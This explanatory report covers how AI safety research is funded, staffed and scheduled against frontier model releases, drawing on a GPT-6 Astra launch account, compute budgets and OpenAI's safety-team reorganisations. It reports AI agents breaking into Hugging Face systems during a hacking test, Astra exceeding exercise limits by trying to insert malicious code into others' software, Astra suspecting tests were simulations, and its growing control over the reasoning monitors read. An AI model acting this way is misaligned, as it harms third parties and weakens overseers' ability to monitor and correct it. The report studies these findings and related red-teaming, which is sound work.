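# How responsible AI research is funded, staffed and timed against product releases

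## What counts as responsible AI research, and how does a model reach release?

Responsible AI research is research on the safety, ethics and evaluation of AI systems. The companies that build those systems, universities, and independent bodies such as government institutes and specialist testing firms all do this research. Much of it bears on whether and when a new model is ready for customers, which the researchers themselves don't decide. The product team builds, schedules and launches what customers use, and works to release dates. For frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, those dates now come every few weeks or months.

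Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, uses "responsible AI" more broadly to cover legal liability, company governance and environmental impact as well as research.

### Safety, ethics and evaluation

Safety researchers try to keep a system from causing serious harm, whether a malicious user is steering it or it goes wrong unprompted. One method is red-teaming, in which they deliberately try to make a model misbehave to find its faults. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has automated part of this with GPT-Red, an AI attacker that hides hostile instructions in material another model will read. Researchers then train the target model to withstand the attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance on the company's own tests rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with its September 2026 model. But when Gray Swan, an outside firm, tested the model with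 its own collection of attacks and 15 tries at each scenario, the attacks still succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

People who work on AI ethics study fairness, privacy and the treatment of the people a system judges or advises. Stanford HAI gives the example of a bank that audits its credit-scoring model. The auditors compare approval and error rates across demographic groups, record their findings, and correct the bias before the bank uses the model.

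Evaluation researchers build the tests that measure what a model can do. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has a 322-question test on troubleshooting virology experiments, written and reviewed by PhD-level virologists. A raw score means little on its own, so SecureBio also gave the test to 36 human experts, who averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set its warning threshold at 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and GPT-6 Astra scored 55.78%.

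Writing those questions and recruiting those experts was long-running research, and the resulting test can be used on one model after another. Running the finished test on Astra was a launch check, which applied a known procedure to one model by a set date. Such checks are called pre-release evaluations, and they test a model's abilities, behaviour and safeguards before customers can use it. They can reveal a fault, but the remedy usually has to exist already. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) credits the model's improved behaviour to "several long-running alignment workstreams". Alignment is the work of making a model act as its developers intend.

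### Teams, cuts and frameworks

In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on responsible AI in industry. They began their search at 2018 because, they explain, most technology companies started engaging actively with responsible AI that year. Several companies later cut their ethics staff. Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in 2022, Twitter laid off most of its machine-learning ethics group the same year, and Microsoft closed its Ethics and Society team in 2023.

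A safety framework is a company's written rules on which risks it tests for and what must happen before release when a model reaches a given risk level. These frameworks spread from 2023. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) dates the company's own, the Preparedness Framework, to December 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of companies pledged to publish such frameworks (OpenAI, 2024).

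### How GPT-6 Astra reached release

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026, four weeks after a test result disrupted its development. The public record of those weeks is unusually detailed, but nearly all of it is OpenAI's own account of what it did.

Research engineers first train the model on very large bodies of data, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and earns a score for each attempt. This takes a great deal of compute, the chips and machine time needed to train, run and test models. It produces checkpoints, saved versions of the unfinished model. A problem found at this stage can halt training. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it secured its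 research systems. It also added monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this uses about a fifth as much compute as the activity being monitored. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had also shifted resources towards safety. Some larger training runs were on hold for longer, and a big one restarted only on August 28.

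Testing starts before training ends. Anthropic saves snapshots of its Claude models during training, including a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Testers can use a version like that to see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. In 2024, OpenAI turned weaknesses in earlier GPT-4o checkpoints into tests for later ones. Problems found at this stage are relatively easy to fix because there is still training left. But the model keeps changing, so a result from June may not hold for the version that ships in September.

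Internal testers then compare the model with the thresholds in the safety framework. OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking covers a model that can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them. In one assessment, company experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and barred themselves from offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had an attack that worked against a build without some of the usual protections. It took 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official version.

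The first warning came on August 6, when OpenAI concluded from early results that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, whatever the plans for release. OpenAI therefore immediately paused internal activities with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the safeguards were in place.

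External evaluators are people or bodies outside the company that test its models or review its risk claims. They work within a testing window, the time between their first access to a model and its release. For Astra they included the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, which simulated a hard hacking exercise where internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra went beyond the limits of the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, for instance by trying to insert malicious code into other people's software. An explicit ban cut that to 2 runs in 500. OpenAI's own test of a comparable temptation had recorded no attacks by Astra, which is a reason to have outsiders design some of the tests.

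What the AISI result says about real use is less certain, because Astra often suspected that the environment was a simulation. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the results. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and had three days with Astra, judged that its own low counts of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. A finding that arrives this late leaves the company to add a safeguard, disclose the problem or move the date. (Customers try models early too, for a different purpose. On the launch page, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, a research head at the legal AI company Harvey praises its legal work in early testing.)

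Safety engineers and red-teamers make the fixes. They can retrain the model to refuse more requests or add filters that block or pause suspect activity. OpenAI did both for Astra. One measured portion of the automated red-teaming took an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, or about 23 years on a single chip. This testing found new ways past the safeguards, which OpenAI then worked to close. Filters are the quicker fix, but they can also disrupt legitimate use. OpenAI warned that Astra's protections would sometimes interrupt legitimate work and would create more friction at launch than it ultimately intended. Anthropic accepted that its filters would block some harmless requests while it continued to improve them.

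The company writes up the results in a system card, the report it publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs past 200 pages and includes tests of political bias and of stereotyping in answers. Such breadth is unusual. Stanford HAI found that almost all developers of frontier models report capability scores but seldom report results on responsible AI benchmarks. If an error turns up after publication, the company has to correct the card when customers already have the model. OpenAI amended the Astra card on September 9 to state the limits of its alignment tests, and on September 22 it replaced health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted.

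A launch needs approval at a release gate, where someone can stop it. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and company leadership decides, with oversight from a board committee. A serious finding at this gate delays the launch or makes it narrower than the product team had planned. OpenAI has also begun to put gates earlier in development, when less finished work is at stake. Its staff could not use Astra widely as a coding agent until it had passed what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls a "blocking alignment evaluation". OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* later argued for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

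Companies can release a model in stages. OpenAI planned to open Astra's advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and then to more security workers, while ordinary users got a more restricted model. Anthropic released one model in two forms, Fable 5.1 for everyone and Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted users. This is a cautious kind of iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, watching how people use it, and correcting faults as they appear. Faults that appear while access is narrow affect fewer people.

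After launch, an automated system monitors Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions, and can pause or end a conversation. OpenAI acknowledges that the system may miss some cases and that harm can happen before it intervenes. A problem found this late can harm customers or bystanders as well as the company. The finding can still help research, because OpenAI builds safety tests from difficult conversations in real use and reuses them for later models.

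### Two clocks

A launch has a set date because many people have to be ready at the same time, whereas a study ends when the researchers have an answer. They often can't predict how many experiments that will take, and they may have to recruit experts, wait for laboratory work, or start again because the first result was ambiguous.

Astra's biology rating shows how a company can release a model before the evidence about its risks is conclusive. The model crossed the warning threshold on three of four tests, but two of those three may have become too easy to be informative. Wet-lab studies, which measure how much an AI model helps people with real laboratory work, could provide better evidence, and OpenAI acknowledges that they may eventually change its conclusion. In the meantime, OpenAI assumed the higher level of risk, applied the matching safeguards and released the model.

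Astra had become much better at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read for signs of misconduct. In AISI's tests, it followed a constraint on that reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's researchers saw the ability grow during reinforcement learning and were fairly sure that some things had not caused it, but on launch day they were still looking for the cause.

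Launch dates can change, as Astra's delay in August shows. That delay allowed time to put the required safeguards in place, a task with a defined end. The study of Astra's reasoning was open-ended, and the launch was not delayed for it.

Academic work can be even slower. Deng and colleagues stopped collecting papers in August 2025 and published their review a year later, whereas Astra went from first alarm to release in four weeks. The two tasks are very different, but the gap matters because models outgrow the tests researchers build for them. HealthBench, a test of medical answers, is little more than a year old, and OpenAI already considers it close to the limit of what it can measure in frontier models. The company is also retiring two of the three tests it used to judge whether a model could help design dangerous biological agents.

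## How much money and computing power does the research get?

Replacing tests that models have outgrown and explaining results like Astra's takes staff and computing power, and companies seldom disclose how much of either goes to safety. The most direct figure is Anthropic's September 2026 estimate that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute during one week in July. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute to one of its safety teams. A group of prominent researchers has called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety.

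### What companies disclose

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, has broken down spending at Minimax, Z.ai and Anthropic, three companies for which it could find enough data. Minimax and Z.ai had to publish detailed accounts when they first sold shares to the public in January 2026. For Anthropic, Epoch relied on figures reported by The Information, a technology news outlet, and calls its estimates somewhat speculative.

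| US$ millions | Anthropic, 2025 | Minimax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Research and development compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for serving customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (with other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other | included in staff | 86 | 48 |

The $4.1 billion for Anthropic is what the company reportedly spent on training its models, which Epoch treats as research compute. Epoch inferred the cost of serving customers from a reported gross margin of 40%. If Anthropic kept 40% of its $4.5 billion in revenue after direct costs, it spent the other 60%, or $2.7 billion, on running the models. The remaining spending covers salaries and everything else.

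Research compute is the largest item in all three columns, at 42% of expenses for Anthropic, 45% for Minimax and 59% for Z.ai. None of the columns has a separate line for safety. Safety researchers' salaries are counted under staff and their experiments under research compute, along with the costs of making the next model more capable.

The Anthropic total may also be too low. Epoch based it on a projected loss of $5.2 billion, which excludes depreciation, among other things. The company's prospectus later showed an operating loss of more than $8 billion for 2025, as Almazora (2026) reported in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*. If revenue was close to $4.5 billion, expenses on this wider measure were more than $12.5 billion. These figures don't show whether the $4.1 billion for training is also too low.

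Companies must disclose their finances before selling shares to the public, so Anthropic's filings of autumn 2026 were an obvious place to look for a safety budget. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This duty gives directors some reason to consider safety when they set budgets, but it doesn't specify how much to spend.

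Mowshowitz (2026) lists ten main takeaways from a close reading of the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. They include $131 billion in cash and roughly $800 billion in compute commitments, but none gives a safety budget. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A week later the company added its third-quarter results, which Rijo (2026) analysed in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of compute rented on short-term contracts and $2.0 billion of charges for a programme that matches donations. It did not single out safety research as a cause.

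The 6% estimate comes from a separate Anthropic publication, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes figures that every frontier developer could report. The estimate covers July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

The 6% figure covers only one week, so a large training run could push it well down and a burst of testing before a launch could push it up. It is also a share of research and development compute. If research and development used half of Anthropic's chips, safety would have about 3% of the total. Anthropic also decided for itself which work to count as safety. It plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor such figures from inside the company, which would help with this problem more than with the others.

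Anthropic also warned against treating the share as a measure of overall effort, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release. The company argued that safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model. This is plausible for much of the work. A researcher who spends a month reading transcripts for signs of deception, for example, uses almost no compute. A company could therefore report a low compute share because its many safety researchers need little compute or because it gives them too few chips, and readers can't tell which from the percentage alone.

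### Where safety work ends

Even a company that wanted to publish a full safety budget would have trouble deciding what to include. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method that helped turn language models into usable chatbots. People compare a model's answers, and training then makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) explains that researchers first developed the method for safety, but it also makes models more likely to respond helpfully. The same training run can teach a model to refuse a request for a weapon and to follow a customer's instructions more closely, so a company could reasonably count all, half or none of the cost as safety spending.

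Monitoring raises a similar problem. If OpenAI counted the compute-intensive monitoring it added in the summer of 2026 as safety work, its reported safety share would rise sharply without any new research. Monitoring protects people, but it is an operating expense and doesn't replace research into why a model misbehaves.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest a way to check such figures. Each company would log every job that runs on its chips, with details such as GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for an hour), the type of work, the user and the data. It would then sort the jobs into those that advance capabilities and those that don't, and publish the totals. They argue that a basic version would be too easy to game if a slowdown depended on it, but think stronger auditing could reduce the error to about 6%.

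That would be good enough to police capabilities research, which takes 66% of compute in their example of a company under no limits, but much less useful for checking a safety share that may itself be only about 6%. Their categories also don't show how much compute goes to safety. In their example of a company that has slowed down, capabilities research falls to 20% of compute and serving customers takes 51%. The other 29% could go to safety research or to many other things. Limiting capabilities work frees up chips, but someone still has to assign them to safety research.

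### Counting papers

Published research is easier to see than budgets, so it can serve as a rough substitute. Delaney and colleagues collected papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published from January 2022 to July 2024. They looked through the companies' websites and searched a preprint server for papers with safety-related terms in the title and a first author who worked at one of the three. They kept papers about making AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or enable large-scale misuse, which excluded most work on fairness or privacy. They then put each of the remaining 80 papers in the category that fitted it best.

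The largest group, with 31 papers, was about making better use of human feedback. Another 19 papers were about interpretability, or working out what is going on inside a model from its internal numbers. Ten were about robustness, or keeping a model reliable on unusual and hostile inputs, and nine were about safety evaluations. The remaining 11 papers covered five other topics, including honesty and attempts to make models forget dangerous knowledge.

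The biggest category is also the one where safety and usefulness are hardest to separate. Without it, the count drops from 80 to 49. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that safety and capabilities research have no clear boundary, and a different but defensible rule would have produced a much smaller field.

These figures show the mix of safety research rather than its share of everything the companies did. Calculating that share requires counting their other publications too, and that count is unreliable. Companies keep much of their best capabilities research to themselves because a competitor could use it. Publishing safety research often does them less competitive harm. A company could therefore have a high share of safety papers while spending most of its money on unpublished work.

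Companies also publish in different places. Anthropic puts many of its safety results on a separate alignment site, so anyone who counts only the posts on its main research page will miss them. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work that has little to do with chatbots, which lowers safety's share of its publications but doesn't show how it treats its frontier models. Counting publications also gives a short blog post the same weight as a year-long study.

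Companies also keep some safety work secret for good reasons. A paper on how a company blocks attacks could help attackers get through, and a safety method that also improves the product may have commercial value. This secrecy biases paper counts against safety research, and nobody outside the companies can say by how much. Paper counts are most useful for spotting topics that companies neglect, and are a poor basis for ranking companies by commitment.

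### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. The company said it would give the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI cofounder and then its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, an OpenAI researcher.

OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team less than a year after promising it 20% of the company's computing power. Citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, Kahn (2024) reported in Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received anything close to that amount. According to these sources, OpenAI reassessed each team's compute budget every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" compute for new projects between reviews. They said managers routinely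 turned down Superalignment's flex requests.

Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, relayed the refusals. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and others took part in the decisions. Neither they nor OpenAI responded to Kahn's requests for comment.

One source told Kahn that the team never learned how OpenAI meant to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. If OpenAI had secured enough chips by July 2023 to supply 100 units of compute a year, the team would get 80 units in all at 20% a year, but only 20 at 5% a year. If most of the compute came at the end, the team might get only three to six units in the first three years and the other 14 to 17 in the fourth.

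The words "to date" also mattered, because they tied the pledge to the chips OpenAI had in 2023. If the company had 100 units of compute in the first year and doubled that every year, a team receiving five units annually would have 5% of the total in the first year and about 0.6% in the fourth.

A later investigation by The New Yorker put the team's share at 1% to 2% of compute, according to a summary by daily.dev, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*. Even that share was on schedule if the commitment allowed OpenAI to provide most of the compute in the fourth year. But OpenAI disbanded the team before then, so it could not make up the difference.

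Kahn's sources were anonymous. They feared losing their jobs, their shares in the company, or both, because departing staff had to sign agreements not to criticise OpenAI. Five said access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members tried and failed to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. The shortage is hard to doubt, because all the sources described it and Leike said publicly after he resigned that "sometimes we were struggling for compute".

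In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising machines more capable than themselves. But its more ambitious ideas stalled for lack of compute, one source said. Sources also told Kahn that once Sutskever had stopped taking part, nobody on the team had enough standing to argue successfully for its share of compute. A pledge with an agreed formula and someone outside the team to enforce it would have depended less on one person.

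Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike that safety work should put much more emphasis on testing models under development and less on theoretical methods for controlling future ones. A company that takes this approach can spend heavily on safety and still put very little into the long-term questions that Superalignment was supposed to answer.

### A third of the research budget

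In May 2024, the month OpenAI closed the team, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and many co-authors called on large technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. In their Science article, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, they argued that capabilities were advancing faster than the methods for controlling them, and that closing the gap would take research breakthroughs as well as better rules.

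According to Epoch's figures, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, and the first column of results below takes each share of that amount. A research budget also includes salaries, which Epoch could not separate from other costs, so the second column adds the whole $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. This makes the second column an upper limit based on Epoch's figures.

| Share | Of training compute ($4.1 billion) | Of training, staff and other costs ($7.0 billion) |
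|---|---|---|
| 6%, Anthropic's July 2026 estimate | $0.25 billion | $0.42 billion |
| 20%, as in OpenAI's pledge | $0.82 billion | $1.40 billion |
| One third, as in the Science article | $1.37 billion | $2.33 billion |

The 6% row applies a share from one week of 2026 to 2025 spending, so it gives a sense of scale, not an estimate of what Anthropic spent. Raising the share from 6% to a third would take more than five times as much money in either column. Even the smaller figure for a third, $1.37 billion, equals about 30% of Anthropic's reported 2025 revenue. It equals about 8% of revenue for the third quarter of 2026 alone, though a third of the research budget would also have been larger by then.

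Superalignment had about 25 people when it closed. A team of that size with $0.82 billion a year would have nearly $33 million per person. It would need either many more people or very expensive experiments to spend that much. Some important safety work is cheap by these standards. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, the portion of Astra's automated red-teaming that OpenAI measured cost about $600,000.

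But the examples that needed little compute partly reflect past budgets, because researchers who can't get chips design studies that don't need them. Superalignment had ideas it lacked the compute to test. The same is true of researchers who want to retrain a frontier model several times to find out which step of training caused a fault. The right share probably depends on how many questions of that kind are waiting, and fixing it at a third ignores that number. A fixed third does grow with the company, unlike OpenAI's pledge, which was tied to its 2023 compute.

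Relabelling is a more serious difficulty. A company told to spend a third on safety could count its existing human-feedback training, monitoring and launch tests as safety work, and get much closer to the target without changing what anyone does. The article's target also covers ethical use, which is reasonable given how much harm falls outside catastrophic risk, but it broadens what companies could count. For the target to mean anything, companies would need a common definition and an auditor with access to their records. A separate minimum for long-running research would also help, since launch checks could otherwise absorb the whole increase.

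Competition is the other obstacle, because a company that moved a quarter of its research chips from capabilities to safety on its own would expect to fall behind its rivals, at least for a while. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will accept outside evaluators even if its rivals don't, but will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does too. A one-third rule would meet the same reluctance unless it applied to all the leading developers at once.

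The one-third figure is therefore less useful as an accounting rule than as a way of saying that AI companies should make safety one of the main uses of their research money. Judging by the only recent compute figure, Anthropic is a long way from doing that.

### Money from outside the companies

Charities and governments can pay for work that companies have little reason to do. Delaney and colleagues looked for such gaps by asking whether each kind of safety research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. They found three areas with few or no papers where they did not expect these incentives to improve much. The first is building "model organisms", small models with a deliberate flaw such as deceptiveness, on which researchers can test remedies. The second is studying the risks that arise when many AI systems interact. The third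 is designing systems to be safe from the outset, for example with a formal proof that guarantees how they will behave.

The prediction has been only partly right. Anthropic has since published model organisms, so an outside funder who relied on the 2024 list alone might have paid for work a company was about to do anyway. It still makes sense to fund work that companies would not otherwise do, because that is where a grant adds most.

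Funding from outside the companies is much smaller than funding inside them. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for technical safety research and planned to spend roughly $40 million over five months. That July the UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a research fund of £15 million, or about $20 million. Its backers include Anthropic, so some of the outside money comes from the industry.

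Together, these two programmes come to about $60 million, or 1.5% of what Anthropic reportedly spent on training in 2025. They are not a total for the field, and both funders support other work. Six percent of that training bill would be about $0.25 billion, so one company's safety compute could be worth about four times as much as two of the best-known outside programmes, even at a share that critics consider far too low.

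Grants can still fund a lot of work when the research mostly needs people. Spending the whole £15 million on chips at $3 an hour would buy more than 6 million GPU-hours, over 30 times what OpenAI used for the measured part of Astra's red-teaming. That is plenty for testing existing models but far too little for training a new frontier model, which is one reason universities struggle to study how such models develop faults. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone was using about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025.

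The balance could shift if people who have grown rich from AI donate some of their money. The $2.0 billion that Anthropic charged to its donation matching programme in one quarter is more than 30 times the combined size of the two research programmes. How much of it will reach safety research depends on the donors and the organisations they choose.

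## Who does the research inside companies, and whom do they report to?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under a research executive to bring them closer to the people who build its models. That same summer, Google decided to move about 90 safety staff from Google DeepMind, which builds its Gemini models, to the department that handles lobbying and public policy. Both companies presented their changes as good for safety, and people who worked at each company criticized them.

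Reporting lines matter because a safety researcher's manager can grant or refuse chips, arrange early access to a model, set deadlines and decide what happens to an unwelcome result.

### Five places to put a team

Companies put responsible AI researchers in roughly five kinds of place. The table shows the usual arrangement for each, though a company can give a team more access or authority than usual.

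| Placement | What staff see, and when | Who sets their schedule | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate research group | Saved or released models, once another team shares them | The group's own leaders | Executives who control budgets and compute |
| Staff embedded in product teams | Plans and early versions of one product | The product manager | The same product manager |
| Central office with a representative in each team | Problems across many products, as representatives report them | The office for its reviews, product teams for launch dates | Senior executives |
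| Unit under policy or legal | Models that other teams submit for testing, often late in development | The head of policy or legal | The same head, then the chief executive |
| Safety group merged into model research | Training runs and checkpoints as they happen | Research leaders, around training runs | The research executive responsible for the next model |

A separate research group can spend years on one question. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team this way. But no launch depends on the group's results, so a product team can ignore results it dislikes. Executives can also limit the group's compute, so they seldom need to overrule it openly.

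A researcher on a product team hears about a feature while it is still a plan. At a bank building a credit-scoring model, for example, the researcher could object to using postcodes as an input before anyone trained the model, when the plan would still be easy to change. But the manager who judges the researcher's work also has to meet the launch date. Embedded researchers also see only their own product, so a fault that affects five products may look like five small problems.

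Some companies set up a central office with a representative in each team, to get early information without leaving the final judgement to the product manager. The representatives report problems as they come up, and the office compares them across products and reviews the serious ones. If the product manager decides the representatives' pay and promotion, the representatives are under the same pressure as embedded staff.

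Staff in a policy or legal department can readily learn what regulators and courts expect, and executives find it hard to ignore a warning that a launch may break the law. But these staff work further from the engineers and may see a model only when someone submits it for review. Their department also has to defend the company in public, so a damaging finding is awkward for their manager.

Safety staff who work inside model research can best observe a model while it is still changing. OpenAI's researchers watched Astra get better at controlling its written reasoning during reinforcement learning. Testers who received only the finished model could not have observed this. Under this arrangement, however, the executive in charge answers for both the model's safety and its progress, and can settle a conflict between them without anyone else hearing of it.

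### What practitioners reported before ChatGPT

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) is an early account of working inside these structures, published more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. The researchers interviewed 26 people in industry whose jobs included projects on fairness or responsible AI. They sorted the practices by how often interviewees mentioned each one and whether it already existed or people only hoped for it.

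Interviewees most often described a lack of accountability, poorly informed trade-offs over performance, incentives that worked against them, and decision-makers who reacted only to outside pressure. A few better practices were emerging, such as company-wide frameworks and measures, formal support for responsible AI work, and active checks for problems. Interviewees wanted companies to invest in preventing harm, count effects on society among their results, make responsible AI part of every department's work, and ensure that decisions at every level matched the company's stated mission.

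Some of the practices emerging then are now ordinary at the leading developers, including company-wide rules such as the safety frameworks that spread from 2023. The power to stop a launch has spread less evenly. Rakova and colleagues presented early findings at a workshop during a machine-learning conference, and one of the workshop's recommendations was to let people at several levels of a company veto a project. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does not have a veto, because it makes recommendations and company leaders decide.

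Rakova and colleagues also borrow the term "tempered radicals" for employees who change a company through small, persistent steps. These employees depend on their standing with colleagues, and the work can suffer when they leave or lose influence, as it did at Superalignment after Sutskever stopped taking part.

Twenty-six interviews can show what practitioners found difficult, but not which structure led to safer products. The companies were also working under different conditions, since a team in 2021 did not have to test a new frontier model every few weeks.

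### OpenAI's safety teams from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI has reorganized its safety staff repeatedly in three years. In late 2023, it gave up looking for a new head for its trust and safety division and replaced the division with three groups, according to The Verge's *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). Safety Systems worked on releasing advanced models safely, Superalignment worked on controlling AI smarter than people, and Preparedness assessed the risks of the company's large general-purpose models.

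In May 2024, OpenAI folded its Superalignment team into wider research efforts, Fortune (2024) reported. The team never got most of its promised compute, and the compute it did get was on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew's summary of The New Yorker's investigation.

OpenAI also closed its AGI Readiness team, which assessed how well prepared the company and the world were for human-level AI. OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In early 2026 the company closed its mission alignment team and moved the team's seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. That team had promoted OpenAI's stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone, so whether it counts as a safety team is debatable.

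A team's work can continue after the team is closed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune that some of the remaining Superalignment staff had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects. But they no longer had a leader whose whole job was to argue for that work, and their new managers had to weigh it against other priorities.

#### The July merger

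In July 2026, Johannes Heidecke, who had run OpenAI's safety systems since 2024, told staff of plans to leave. Zeff reported in WIRED that the departure followed a reorganisation meant to integrate the safety and research teams. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems.

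Chen's written explanation was that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, and so had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". In a statement to WIRED, Chen added that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in the main decisions about models, products and launches.

This argument is reasonable but incomplete. If a company has four weeks between a nearly finished model and its launch, and two departments spend one of them arranging access and agreeing on tests, they have used a quarter of the time. Safety staff who already work with the people training the model can start at once. But OpenAI chooses how often to release models, and in the passages WIRED quoted, Chen treated the faster pace as fixed and arranged the safety organisation to suit it.

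The merger combined OpenAI's safety and research teams and left the product teams separate, under the company's president, Greg Brockman. Safety staff therefore don't report to the people whose main task is to launch products. But they now share an executive with the staff working to make the next model more capable, and a serious safety finding can delay that work too.

According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead. Frequent changes are disruptive in themselves, because each time researchers have to work out again who will give them access to a model and who will listen when they object.

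#### The dispute over Preparedness

At the end of 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of its Preparedness team at $555,000 a year plus equity, and Sam Altman warned that the job would be stressful (Fortune, 2025). The new head would be part of Safety Systems and work with the research, policy and product teams, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The duties included working out how a model could cause serious harm, testing its abilities and setting risk thresholds.

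Dylan Scandinaro took the job in February 2026. Six months later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the company's models broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the team's work, with separate people responsible for biological risk and for hacking. Scandinaro moved to work on the risks of AI systems that help build their own successors, according to *OpenAI Disbands Its Third Safety Team in Two Years* (Fame Systems, 2026).

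OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, which had published Constantin's article. The company said it had research leaders for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. In both accounts, as Constantin points out in an update, senior staff now divide the work by subject. The remaining dispute is over whether they still make up a team.

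Brockman's reason for the restructuring was similar to Chen's in July. According to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, he said that more capable models needed stronger safeguards and that the change would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". Dividing the work by subject also has practical advantages, because it takes a biologist to judge whether a model could help someone grow a virus and a security engineer to judge whether it could break into a browser.

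Constantin's main objection is that no single team now has the whole picture. This matters most for dangers that involve more than one specialty. The Hugging Face break-in, for instance, required a model that was good at hacking and also went beyond the limits of its test. A hacking specialist might concentrate on the first trait and an alignment researcher on the second, but someone has to judge how dangerous the two are together. OpenAI says this is Jain's job, so the quality of that judgment depends heavily on how much time and support Jain has for it.

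Staff were uneasy about more than reporting lines. One person told the Financial Times of "a bubbling sense of anxiety" that the company was not focused enough, and others described frustration and burnout. Many people were also leaving at the time, including executives with no safety role, so the reorganisation was probably only part of the cause.

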